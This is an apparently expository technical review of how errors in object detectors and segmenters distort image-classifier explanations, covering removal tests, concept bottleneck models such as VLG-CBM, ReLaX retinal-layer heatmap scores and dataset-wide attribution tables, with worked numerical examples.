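This is good evidence that Hide and Seek responds to how much a classifier relies on real image content overall, but much weaker evidence that it ranks concepts correctly, because the test averages over all concepts. A classifier that depends on the block probably also gives the correct class a lower probability when the block is missing, which leaves less room for any mask to lower it further. Masking random patches might also pass the test for this reason, but the paper reports no such control.

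### How detector precision can reverse a ranking

Tokas and colleagues also varied the mask size by replacing the 1.5 in the threshold with other values. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, the mask covers 7% of the patches at 1.5, 4% at 1.75 and 2% at 2. On both datasets, the correlation with the standard stayed roughly flat up to 1.75, so masks that were somewhat too large did little harm. Above 1.75 the correlation fell sharply, probably because very small masks left enough of the concept visible for the classifier to use.

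The sweep made every concept's mask larger or smaller together, which can change all the scores without changing their order. Detector errors are more of a threat to the ranking because they differ between concepts. If some masks land on the wrong object, the average becomes

measured effect = precision × true effect + (1 − precision) × effect of removing the wrong object

Suppose that removing the wrong object changes the probability by 0.02.

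| Concept | True effect | Detector precision | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.216 |
| Beak | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.229 |

The classifier depends more on the red patch, but the test ranks the beak first. More photographs won't correct this, because the averages converge to the wrong values. The detector would need a precision of about 0.75 for the test to rank the red patch first.

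Dividing by the standard deviation, as Hide and Seek does, makes the reversal worse. Suppose the effect of removing an object varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.10. With perfect detection, the global scores are 3.0 for the patch and 2.4 for the beak. The wrong masks add variation, and the scores become 1.3 for the patch and 2.1 for the beak.

Errors can also make a concept look more important than it is. If the regions the detector mistakes for "red patch" contain a strong cue whose removal lowers the probability by 0.40, the measured effect rises to 0.33. Checking a sample of each concept's masks by hand would reveal such differences, and the same sample can help correct the biased averages, as described in a later section.

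Hide and Seek can have this problem because it always takes 50 images, however rare the concept is. When Tokas and colleagues took the images from UTKFace instead of CelebA, the correlation with the CelebA standard fell from 0.615 to 0.463. With LFW, another face dataset, it was 0.571. UTKFace photographs are cropped so tightly that hats, necklaces and bald heads are often out of the frame, so the method must have masked something else in many of them.

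Low precision could also have affected one of their findings about captioning models. They tested 10 models on 10,780 photographs of people and report that toasters made the captions more male in 8 of the models. If fewer than 50 of those photographs show a toaster, some of the masks must have covered other things, such as a kitchen worktop.

### What masks leave behind and what fills add

A mask that is slightly too small leaves a rim of the object, and a classifier may still recognise the object from that rim. Dilating (widening) the mask removes it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a 13×13-pixel dilation for this purpose. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used a 24×24-pixel dilation on masks from SAM 3.

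These dilations add about 6 and 12 pixels on each side. That makes little difference to a mask of a car, but the mask of a bird's leg four pixels wide grows to 16 or 28 pixels. The test then mostly measures the effect of the area around the leg. Dilation may also miss an object's shadow or reflection, which *OSOR* (2026), a method for erasing objects from photographs, includes in the area to remove.

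The mask's outline can also reveal what the object is. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares object-shaped masks with broken-up ones to isolate this effect. A rectangular mask would hide the outline, but it might also cover neighbouring objects, and a classifier could associate the rectangle with a box or a crate.

Black fill can favour one label in brain scans as well as in ultrasound images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a scan in which a classifier correctly detected a tumour. When black patches covered other parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. In a removal test, the covered parts would count as evidence for a tumour.

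Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b. They trained W and b to give masked images the same label as the originals. Across several medical datasets, this reduced the bias about as well as methods that need more computation, and sometimes better. But because the training rewards the original label even when a mask hides the evidence for it, the correction may shrink real effects in removal tests along with false ones.

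Hide and Seek chooses a fill separately for each image, so one concept may be mostly blackened and another mostly blurred. Part of the difference between the two concepts' scores would then come from the fills. The standard avoids this by always using black, but black hides dark hair poorly.

### Edited photographs and their controls

An inpainting model fills the gap with plausible background, so the result looks more like an ordinary photograph, but the model can also change pixels outside the mask. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that standard inpainting leaves traces across the whole background, as well as a seam around the edit. One program for spotting AI-edited images was right 95% of the time when given only the background. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers restored the original pixels outside the mask. Restoring those pixels is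 therefore a sensible precaution in a removal test, although it doesn't remove the seam.

A no-change control measures the effect of image editing by itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies removal tests to models that answer questions about images. For one model and 500 images, the researchers ran the editor once to remove an object and once with instructions to change nothing. They measured how far each edit shifted the model's answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

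| When the model explained its answer | Shift with no intended change | Shift after removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| After answering | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Before answering | 0.079 | 0.138 |

Removal had a clearly larger effect than editing alone, which still produced shifts 36% and 57% as large. Subtracting the control from the removal result doesn't correct for this exactly, because the measure counts every shift as positive, so random changes never cancel out. The signed change in one label's probability would be easier to correct.

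The same researchers discarded an edit if it changed more than 20% of the pixels or if less than half of the changed area lay inside the object's mask from Grounding DINO and SAM. Only 36% of the candidates from one dataset and 41% from the other passed all the filters. In a manual check of 141 examples that passed, 88% had a correct edit and description. The overlap rule measures precision but not recall, so an edit that erased only a dog's head could pass. The rule also depends on a detector, so it may reject good edits of objects that the detector can't find.

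*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* describes a filter for visible seams that rejects an edit if the colours in a ring around the mask change by more than 45 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers then ran Grounding DINO on 5,000 edited images from each of two sets. It no longer detected the object in 93% of one set and 80% of the other. However, the researchers also reviewed a random tenth of their data by eye and judged every example acceptable. If a fifth of the removals in a set had really failed, this review should have found many failures. Either Grounding DINO often detected objects that were gone, or the reviewers were too lenient.

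The classifier's output can't show whether a removal worked. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) proposes to count removal as successful if drops in class probability accompany drops in the concept's importance score. But if the classifier doesn't use the concept, even a perfect removal will change neither.

Some datasets make inpainting unnecessary because their images are assembled from separate parts. Wang and Lu ran their main tests on such datasets, including Waterbirds, which places birds on land or water backgrounds. They could keep the bird and replace only the background, using the same process that created the images.

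For ordinary photographs, a second inpainting model can show whether a result depends on how the first one fills in removed objects. Wen and colleagues removed objects from 307 scenes and measured how much the descriptions by 19 vision-language models changed. They had people check every edit and discarded the failed removals, which left 1,306 edited images. They then remade all of these with a different type of inpainting model. In both sets, the models responded more strongly than people did to the removal of large objects, which was the study's main finding. Changes outside the masks were only weakly related to object size, so they are unlikely to explain this finding. But both sets used the same SAM 3 masks, so comparing them couldn't reveal errors in the masks themselves.

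## Concept models trained on detector labels

A removal test examines an already trained classifier, so detector errors distort the explanation but not the predictions. In a concept bottleneck model trained on detector labels, the errors can affect the predictions too. The model first scores a list of named concepts in a photograph, then predicts the class from those scores alone. The scores serve as the explanation, and a user who spots a wrong score can in principle correct it and get a better prediction.

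In a common version, both steps are linear. A network turns the photograph into a list of features z, and the model computes

concept scores g = Az

class scores = Bg + b

The contribution of concept i to class j is its score times its weight, gᵢ × Bⱼᵢ, and the explanation lists the largest contributions.

To learn the first step, the model needs labels for the concepts in each training photograph. Human labels are expensive, so some researchers use a detector to label the photographs instead. The model then learns to call something a "red shoulder patch" if the detector accepts it as one.

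### A missed attribute on a Gothic monument

The effect of a missed concept is easiest to see when the finished model still includes the segmenter. In *Greybox XAI*, Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022) classified photographs of monuments into four architectural styles. A segmenter marks attributes such as pointed arches, the pipeline reduces its output to a list of which of the 15 attributes are present, and a logistic regression predicts the style from that list. Accuracy was 97.65% with attributes annotated by people and 94.04% with attributes from the segmenter.

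In one photograph of a Gothic monument, the segmenter found two kinds of attribute and missed a third kind completely. The two were enough for the regression to correctly predict "Gothic", but the explanation left out the third. The explanation was still faithful to the regression, which never received the third kind, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the monument lacked it.

Missing some copies of an attribute had no effect, because the list only records whether the attribute appears. In another photograph, the segmenter detected attributes that the monument didn't have, and both the predicted style and the explanation were wrong.

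Missing an attribute can also change the predicted class if the remaining attributes favour another class. Baroque and Renaissance monuments share rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes, whose weights add up to 0.30 for Baroque and 0.06 for Renaissance. The serliana, a three-part opening with an arch in the middle, counts most towards Renaissance. If the segmenter misses it, the classifier will probably label a Renaissance building with the three shared attributes as Baroque.

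### How VLG-CBM turns boxes into labels

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, used a detector only to prepare the training data:

1. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as "black and white striped head" for a bird species.
2. Grounding DINO searches each training photograph for the concepts listed for that photograph's class.
3. Boxes with a confidence at or below a threshold T are discarded. The main experiments use T = 0.15.
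4. A concept gets the label 1 if it has at least one remaining box in the photograph, and 0 otherwise. Concepts that never get a box are dropped.
5. The concept layer learns to predict these labels from the features of an existing network.
6. A final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, using only a few concepts per class.

The finished model doesn't run Grounding DINO. For a photograph of a bobolink, it predicted the right species and listed "black v on the back" with a contribution of 4.30 and "black and white striped head" with 1.94. The other concepts added less than 0.4 in total. The list doesn't show whether Grounding DINO's training boxes for "black v on the back" were correct.

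The second step also puts information about the class into the labels. Grounding DINO searches gull photographs for a red shoulder patch only if the language model listed one for gulls. Otherwise, those photographs get the label 0 whatever they show. For classes whose list includes the concept, accurate labels depend on the detector drawing no box when the concept is absent. Female red-winged blackbirds, for example, are streaky brown and usually have no bright red patch. If Grounding DINO draws a box for the patch on them, the model learns to predict red shoulder patches for streaky brown birds. It may still name the species correctly, but its explanation will be false.

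Srivastava and colleagues used the boxes to crop images as well as to assign labels. During training, they sometimes cropped a photograph to one of its boxes and labelled the crop with only that box's concept. If a box for "pointed beak" covers the whole bird, the model is trained to predict "pointed beak" from the whole bird and to predict that every other concept is absent.

### What the confidence threshold does

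Srivastava and colleagues checked the labels by comparing Grounding DINO's output with the human concept labels in CUB, the bird dataset. They also trained models at three thresholds for CUB and for Places365, limiting each class to an average of five concepts.

| Threshold | Mean precision (CUB) | Mean recall (CUB) | Class accuracy, CUB | Class accuracy, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.715 | 0.993 | 76% | 42% |
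| 0.15 | 0.716 | 0.969 | 76% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 0.712 | 0.871 | 76% | 41% |

At every threshold, more than a quarter of the positive labels were wrong. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge the false positives but conclude that their effect "is minimal". They cite the model's class accuracy and the photographs that score highest for particular concepts, which do seem to show those concepts.

Raising Grounding DINO's confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 did not raise precision, as it would have if it had removed mostly wrong boxes. For every 1,000 concepts present, the averages imply about 993 correct labels and 396 wrong ones at 0.10, and 871 correct and 352 wrong at 0.20. The higher threshold therefore removed 122 correct labels and 44 wrong ones, which is almost the same mix as before. In this range, Grounding DINO's confidence is a very weak guide to whether a label is right.

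The same figures could come from a detector that accepts nearly everything. A detector that accepted everything would have a recall of 1, and its precision would equal the proportion of searches in which the concept was present. If Srivastava and colleagues searched only for concepts typical of each species, that proportion could easily be about 0.7. If they searched for every concept in every photograph, it would be much lower, and a precision of 0.715 would show that the detector could tell present concepts from absent ones. The paper doesn't report which they did or how often Grounding DINO correctly found nothing.

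Wrong labels can be harmless if they are random. Suppose the detector misses a fraction m of real patches and reports a patch in a fraction f of the photographs without one. A photograph that has a probability p of containing a patch then gets a positive label with probability

f + (1 − m − f) · p

This still increases with p as long as m and f add up to less than 1, so a model trained on enough photographs would rank them correctly. But the errors in VLG-CBM can't be fully random, because a false positive can only occur in a class that has the concept on its list.

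### Confident boxes around nothing

The threshold may have so little effect because Grounding DINO is trained to match a phrase to a region, on the assumption that the region exists. In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) tested it with phrases that matched nothing in the image, including "blue mask" and the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". They used brain scans, chest X-rays, and images of coffee leaves and tomato seeds.

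Grounding DINO still returned boxes, often with higher confidence than it gave to real targets. Most of these boxes covered a large part of the image, and a box around the entire image often had one of the highest confidence scores. Raising the confidence threshold in such cases would remove real targets first.

Box size was a better filter. Mumuni and Mumuni rejected boxes that covered more than a set share of the image, then passed the rest to SAM. They scored the masks with the Dice coefficient, an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 like IoU. For one coffee-leaf disease, a limit of 12% of the image raised the score from 0.08 to 0.94. The score rose less for skin lesions, from 0.58 to 0.78, because lesions can fill much of the image and the limit had to be 90%.

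These images are very different from bird photographs, but the flat precision on CUB suggests that confidence is a poor filter there too. A size limit would probably help with small parts, since a box for "beak" that covers the whole bird is clearly wrong. It would not help much with concepts such as "small round body", whose correct box is the whole bird, or with small boxes on the wrong part.

### Why class accuracy can't settle the question

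Srivastava and colleagues showed that a concept model can predict classes well even when its concepts mean nothing. They replaced the trained concept layer with random weights and trained only the final layer. On CUB, with five concepts per class and a network already trained to recognise the species, the model with the random layer reached 68.9% accuracy. Their VLG-CBM reached 75.8%, the original network 76.7%, and LF-CBM, an earlier method with named concepts, 53.5%.

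They also proved why this can happen. If the network has d features and the model has k random concepts, the expected squared error in reproducing any linear classifier on those features is at most

λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

when k is below d, and zero otherwise. Here w is the classifier's weights and λ measures how much the features vary. With at least as many random concepts as features, the final layer can undo the random mixing and recover everything the network knew.

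Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting the number of concepts that each class may use, which often widens the accuracy gap between a trained concept layer and a random one. On CUB, with a limit of five concepts and features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, VLG-CBM scored 60.4% and the random layer 25.4%. But the limit doesn't ensure that the concepts match their names. If the labels for "red shoulder patch" mark every photograph of a red-winged blackbird, that one concept is enough to identify the species, and the model will easily beat the random layer.

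*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a test of this possibility. The researchers replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". They kept each phrase assigned to the same classes as the name it replaced, then ran the original code to label the photographs and train the model. In the examples shown, the model still predicted the right species from just one or two of these concepts.

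Grounding DINO must have drawn boxes for the phrases, because VLG-CBM drops any concept without one. The word "bird" in each phrase may have helped. The labels then taught the model which species had been assigned "bird pizza". The paper attributes this to the class-by-class search and also presents a version that searches for every concept in every photograph. This version needs many more detector runs, because Grounding DINO accepts only 256 tokens (pieces of text) at a time. A false box for "red shoulder patch" on a gull also becomes a wrong label, though such an error at least stops the concept from matching one species perfectly.

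### Swapping parts between models

Another test beyond accuracy is whether two models represent a concept in the same way. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five models separately, then paired the part of one model that scores concepts with the part of another that predicts the class. The combination should work about as well as the originals if both models represent a concept such as "grey legs" in the same way, and should fail if each represents it differently.

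The first test used simple drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. The setting λ controls the weight given to correct concepts relative to correct classes during training.

| λ | Accuracy with own parts | Accuracy after swapping | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest setting, the models classified almost every drawing correctly, although their concept scores were barely better than chance. Swapping revealed this mismatch, as accuracy fell to about 20%, the level expected from guessing.

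On CUB, with human labels for all 112 concepts and λ = 1, swapping lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 70.2%. This shows that the five models learned nearly the same concepts, but models trained on the same labels can all learn the same mistake. If Grounding DINO marks every female blackbird as having a red patch, separately trained models will probably all score the patch highly on streaky brown birds, and their parts will still be interchangeable. A better test for detector errors would swap in concept scores from a model trained on human labels. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez leave machine-generated labels for future work.

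Disagreement between models still helps identify unreliable scores in individual photographs. For a groove-billed ani, an all-black bird, the five models gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the predicted species was wrong.

### Do the scores come from the right body part?

CUB's human concept labels have a problem similar to VLG-CBM's. Most researchers use a version in which every photograph of a species has the same labels, decided by majority vote. A concept can therefore be labelled present in a photograph that doesn't show it, because the bird is facing away or is the other sex. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these species-level labels agreed with the original labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time.

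Accuracy depends heavily on whether the labels describe the species or the individual photograph. In the swapping study, feeding species-level labels directly into the final layer gave 99.5% accuracy, because the set of labels effectively identifies the species. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels for individual photographs, the best reached 37.5%. Those labels are noisy, with only one annotator per photograph, so a good concept model could do somewhat better. But concept models usually exceed 70%, which suggests that their concept scores contain a lot of information about the species beyond the named concepts.

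To find out where the scores come from, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. They took the patch with the highest score and measured its distance from the point people had marked for the relevant body part. In an image 224 pixels wide, the patch counts as correct if it lies within about 34 pixels of the mark at a tolerance of 0.15, or within 112 pixels at a tolerance of 0.50. The table gives the proportion of correct patches for models trained on the two kinds of label.

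| Body part and tolerance | Species-level labels | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All parts, 0.50 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| All parts, 0.15 | 0.422 | 0.476 |
| Head and bill, 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body, 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing, 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail, 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg, 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The score of 0.946 mostly shows that the model's patches fall on the bird. At the stricter tolerance, more than half of them are in the wrong place. When the model is trained on species-level labels, its patches tend to fall on the head even when the concept is about the body, wing or tail. This makes sense because the head is a good indicator of the species, which determines every label. Training on labels for each photograph reduces this error, although localization remains poor for tails and legs. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that these parts are too small and too near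 the edge of the bird for the model's coarse grid.

They then blurred the body part that each concept refers to. In the patch-based model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, this lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 and those of other concepts by only 0.135. They also tested a concept embedding model, which gives the final layer a list of numbers for each concept as well as its score. Its scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and a user reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

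This audit used no detector and did not test VLG-CBM. Its results show what a model can learn when its labels are determined by species. Grounding DINO's labels can vary between photographs of one species, but they vary very little if the detector accepts nearly every concept it looks for. The audit also covers only concepts that were present and that the model correctly reported, so it can't show how often the model gives an absent concept a high score.

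The disagreement between the two sets of human labels makes VLG-CBM's precision of about 0.715 uncertain as well. Some of the Grounding DINO boxes counted as false may mark real concepts that an annotator missed or a majority vote removed.

### CLIP scores for absent objects

Many concept models use CLIP's similarity between a photograph and the concept's name as the label or score, instead of using a detector. Srivastava and colleagues turned to Grounding DINO partly because such scores often don't match the image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem by comparing photographs of a class with the concept visible, photographs of the same class without it visible, and photographs of a class that never has it.

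| Dataset | Right class, concept visible | Right class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often a group without the concept scored higher than the group with it, so 50% is no better than guessing. CLIP's scores hardly changed when the concept disappeared but clearly fell when the class changed. A score for "beak" on CUB therefore mostly reflects whether the photograph shows the kind of bird that has that beak.

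This test is informative because it compares photographs within one class. If Kazmierczak and colleagues had compared only the first and third groups, CLIP would have seemed good at finding concepts. The same within-class comparison would work for Grounding DINO's labels, for example by counting how often it finds a red patch on male and on female blackbirds.

### Better training or better labels

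*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) compares a new training objective, designed to be less sensitive to wrong labels, with binary cross-entropy, the standard objective, which VLG-CBM also uses. In an example with the concept "white underparts", the model trained with binary cross-entropy stayed confident after the researchers covered the underparts, while the one trained with the new objective became much less certain. The new objective should help most with scattered errors, because if nearly every photograph of a species has the same wrong label, the training data contain little to contradict it.

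Human labels can supply the missing evidence. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses gold-standard annotations to judge concepts learned from machine labels, since their quality isn't guaranteed. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes correcting such concepts with a small number of human annotations. It would be efficient to annotate photographs of the right class that lack the concept, such as female blackbirds, because the concept label and the species label disagree on them. A random sample would contain few of these, since most photographs would show a class that the detector never searched for the concept.

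## Heatmap scores per retinal layer and per bounding box

When a researcher uses a mask only to add up the scores of a finished heatmap, errors in the mask change the reported totals, such as "36% of the heatmap's score lies in this layer of the retina", but not the heatmap or the classifier. A concept model, in contrast, can learn its detector's mistakes.

### Two scores and how a boundary error changes them

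The region share and the pointing game both reduce a heatmap to a number of this kind. Let A be the heatmap's positive scores and let M be a mask, with the value 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. Then, summing over all pixels,

region share = Σ M·A / Σ A

Over a set of images,

pointing game score = hits / (hits + misses)

where a hit is an image whose highest point falls inside the mask.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. A flat heatmap gets a region share equal to the fraction of the image the mask covers. A share of 0.5 is therefore high if the mask covers 5% of the image, but only matches a flat heatmap's share if the mask covers half.

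If a segmenter gets some pixels wrong, the region share changes by

(share of the score in wrongly included pixels) − (share of the score in wrongly omitted pixels)

Suppose a retinal layer holds half of the heatmap's score, spread evenly across its thickness, and the segmenter misses a strip 3 pixels deep along one edge. If the layer is 10 pixels thick, its share falls from 0.50 to 0.35. If it is 40 pixels thick, its share falls only to about 0.46. The segmenter may also assign the missing strip to a neighbouring layer. In the 10-pixel case, a neighbour with a share of 0.25 would then rise to 0.40 and overtake the thin layer.

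The error in a layer's share also depends on where the heatmap's score lies within the layer. If the 10-pixel layer's whole score were in the missing strip, its share would drop to zero, and if none of the score were there, its share wouldn't change. The mask's IoU would be 0.7 in both cases, so IoU alone doesn't measure how wrong a region share is. The pointing game is less sensitive to small errors, since the missing strip would matter only if it contained the heatmap's highest point.

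### ReLaX and the layers of the retina

Wen, Sorenson and Ehrlich (2021), in *ReLaX*, computed region shares for the layers of the retina. They used optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section as a stack of thin bands. Their classifier sorts scans into four classes:

- choroidal neovascularization (CNV), in which new blood vessels grow beneath the retina
- diabetic macular edema (DME), in which fluid collects in the central retina
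- drusen, which are deposits under the retina
- normal

The classifier, based on a network called EfficientNet-B2, got only two of 968 test scans wrong. To explain a prediction, ReLaX makes a Grad-CAM heatmap and runs a segmenter that divides the scan into seven retinal layers plus the regions above and below the retina. The score of layer i is

Rᵢ = 100 × (heatmap total in layer i) / (heatmap total in all seven layers)

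Wen and colleagues left the regions above and below the retina out of the total because their large area could distort the percentages. This choice changes the effect of a boundary error. In the 10-pixel layer example, suppose the whole heatmap score lies in the retina and the segmenter assigns the missing strip to the region below the retina. The total then also loses the strip's score, so the layer's share is 0.35/0.85, or 0.41. The other layers' shares each rise by 18%, although their scores are unchanged.

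The table lists the average layer scores (in per cent) for correctly classified scans, from the top layer of the retina to the bottom. The standard deviations (SD) are calculated from the paper's figures for the two misclassified scans.

| Layer | CNV (SD) | Normal (SD) | DME | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner limiting membrane | 5.4 (2.6) | 8.0 (1.5) | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| Nerve fibre to inner plexiform | 14.0 (4.5) | 20.5 (3.0) | 14.2 | 23.7 |
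| Inner nuclear | 12.3 (4.3) | 8.8 (1.9) | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Outer plexiform | 12.7 (3.8) | 10.0 (1.2) | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| Outer nuclear to inner segment | 35.9 (6.9) | 30.9 (3.1) | 41.4 | 27.7 |
| Inner segment ellipsoid | 9.9 (2.8) | 13.2 (1.8) | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Outer segment to pigment epithelium | 9.8 (3.0) | 8.8 (1.3) | 9.1 | 7.4 |

Two layers have the highest scores in every class, which Wen and colleagues attribute to their size. The heatmap's low resolution makes this explanation likely. EfficientNet-B2 reduces a scan 260 pixels wide to a grid of about 9 × 9 values by its last convolutional layer. If the retina fills a quarter of the scan's height, all seven retinal layers share about two rows of that grid. Neighbouring layers then have similar scores per pixel, so their shares of the heatmap mostly reflect their thickness. Fluid that thickens a layer would raise its share even if the classifier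 didn't rely on that layer more. Dividing each share by the layer's area would help separate the effect of size from the classifier's reliance on the layer, but the paper doesn't report the areas.

### Testing ReLaX's claim about segmentation errors

The segmenter was a U-Net, a common type of network for medical images, trained only on scans of patients with DME. Wen and colleagues judged by eye that it did worst on CNV scans, where it had significant difficulty with the irregular region under the retina. It also picked up noise above the retina in a normal scan. They couldn't measure these errors because the scans have no reference masks.

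They nevertheless conclude that segmentation errors "do not significantly impede" the quality of the explanations. Their evidence is a set of histograms, one for each combination of layer and class. In correctly classified scans, most layer scores lie close to the average for that layer and class.

The histograms show that the scores are consistent, but they don't show that the scores are correct. If the segmenter removed 3 pixels from a 10-pixel layer in every scan, each scan that should score 0.50 would score 0.35. The scores would still cluster around their average, because the average would have moved too. A segmenter trained on one disease could easily make the same mistake on most scans of another disease.

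A consistent error of this kind could affect one of the paper's medical findings. Wen and colleagues note that CNV has the highest score of any class in the lowest layer, which fits with blood vessels growing up from beneath. But CNV's score is only 0.7 points higher than DME's (9.8% versus 9.1%). If the layer is 5 pixels thick, moving its boundary by half a pixel would change its score by about one point. On CNV scans, the segmenter also performed worst in this part of the retina. More scans wouldn't help, because the sampling error in the CNV average is only about 0.2 points.

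The medical comparison is also too flexible to check the masks. Drusen form under the retina as well, yet the drusen class has the lowest score in the lowest layer. The paper suggests that the classifier relies on the tops of the humps that drusen cause, which reach into higher layers. That may be true, but then either a high or a low score in the lowest layer could count as agreement with medical knowledge.

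The standard deviations are 1.5 to 3 times as large for CNV as for normal scans. Segmentation errors that vary between scans would increase the spread, but so would the disease itself, since damaged retinas differ from each other more than healthy ones do. Hand-drawn layers for a few dozen CNV scans would help separate the two causes.

This extra variation matters because Wen and colleagues propose flagging predictions with unusual layer scores. The check worked for one of the classifier's two mistakes, a DME scan labelled normal, in which one layer was 5.8 standard deviations from the normal average. In the other, a drusen scan labelled CNV, no layer was more than 1.74 standard deviations from the CNV average. One layer scored 7.4 points above that average, which is 1.7 standard deviations with the CNV spread but would be about 2.5 with the smaller spread of normal scans. If segmentation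 errors caused part of the CNV spread, they made this mistake harder to catch.

Fewer than 20 of the 242 correctly classified CNV scans had a higher score in the top layer than this drusen scan. A threshold low enough to flag it could therefore also flag as many as 19 correct predictions. The histograms contain only correct predictions, so they can't show that predictions with unusual scores are less likely to be right.

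### Equal accuracy in a pancreas study

*A Unified Framework for the Detection and Classification of Fatty Pancreas* (Anghel, Ceausescu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine masks with reference masks directly, but measured classification accuracy instead of explanations. Its pipeline outlines the pancreas and the nearby splenic vein in an ultrasound image. It cuts small patches from the pancreas and from the fat just below the vein, then classifies the patient by how similar the two textures are, because a fatty pancreas looks more like fat.

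They ran this on 107 patients. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five classification methods.

| Method | Reference masks | Machine masks, direct comparison | Machine masks, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.6 | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| Support vector machine | 90.7 | 92.5 | 89.7 |
| Random forest | 91.6 | 90.7 | 89.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.7 | 90.6 | 88.0 |
| K-means clustering | 86.0 | 87.9 | 87.8 |

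Each patient accounts for 0.9 percentage points, so the results from the two sets of masks differ by at most about two patients in the direct comparison. Anghel and colleagues suggest that the pipeline tolerates shifted boundaries because it compares two textures instead of measuring either one alone. This is plausible, since most patches from a slightly shifted pancreas mask still contain pancreas.

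But the test was fairly lenient. In each run, the researchers trained the segmenters on about 90% of the images and then produced masks for all 107 patients, so most masks were for images the segmenters had been trained on. On held-out images, the pancreas masks had a mean IoU of only 0.57. The direct comparison also seems to come from a favourable run. Over five runs with retrained segmenters, four of the five methods were 1 to 3 points less accurate with the segmenters' masks than with reference masks.

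Even exactly equal accuracy would not be evidence about an explanation. Accuracy only measures whether each patient falls on the correct side of a threshold, and a mask can change a lot without moving any patient across it. Anghel and colleagues didn't score any heatmaps. In ReLaX, the classifier never receives the masks, so its accuracy would stay at 99.8% even if the segmenter labelled every layer at random and made the layer scores meaningless.

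### From single heatmaps to dataset-wide tables

Masks can also carry errors into summaries of many heatmaps. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) introduced Segment Attribution Tables, which show the parts of an image that a classifier tends to rely on across a whole class:

1. Make a heatmap for each photograph.
2. Give an open-vocabulary segmenter a list of names, such as "eyes", "ears" and "body" for Chihuahuas.
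3. Compute the mean heatmap score inside each mask, and take its absolute value.
4. Rank the segments within each photograph, with 1 for the highest mean.
5. Average the scores or ranks across photographs.

Mask errors affect a mean score differently from a region share. If the score is uniform within a segment, a mask that misses part of the segment still gives the correct mean. A mask that extends into an area with zero score lowers the mean but doesn't change the region share. Hinns and Martens widened their masks by two pixels because the masks were often too tight and the heatmaps tended to score edges highest. This probably helps with a firetruck, but if a dog's eye is only a few pixels wide, much of the widened mask would cover fur.

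Missed segments are a bigger problem for the averages. "Relative" aggregation averages each segment only over the photographs where the segmenter found it. "Absolute" aggregation averages over all photographs, giving a missed segment a score of zero and a rank just below the last segment found. Hinns and Martens warn that the absolute ranking depends heavily on the segmenter and favours segments that the segmenter finds often.

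A small miss rate can be enough to change the order. Suppose the heatmap always scores a Chihuahua's eyes highest and its head second, and the segmenter finds nine other segments, including the head, in every photograph. When the segmenter misses the eyes, they get rank 10 and the head moves up to rank 1. If it finds the eyes in a fraction d of the photographs, the average ranks are

eyes: d + 10(1 − d)

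head: 2d + (1 − d)

With d = 0.6, the average score is 4.6 for the eyes and 1.6 for the head. The head ranks above the eyes once the segmenter misses the eyes in more than 10% of the photographs, even though the heatmap never scored the head higher than the eyes.

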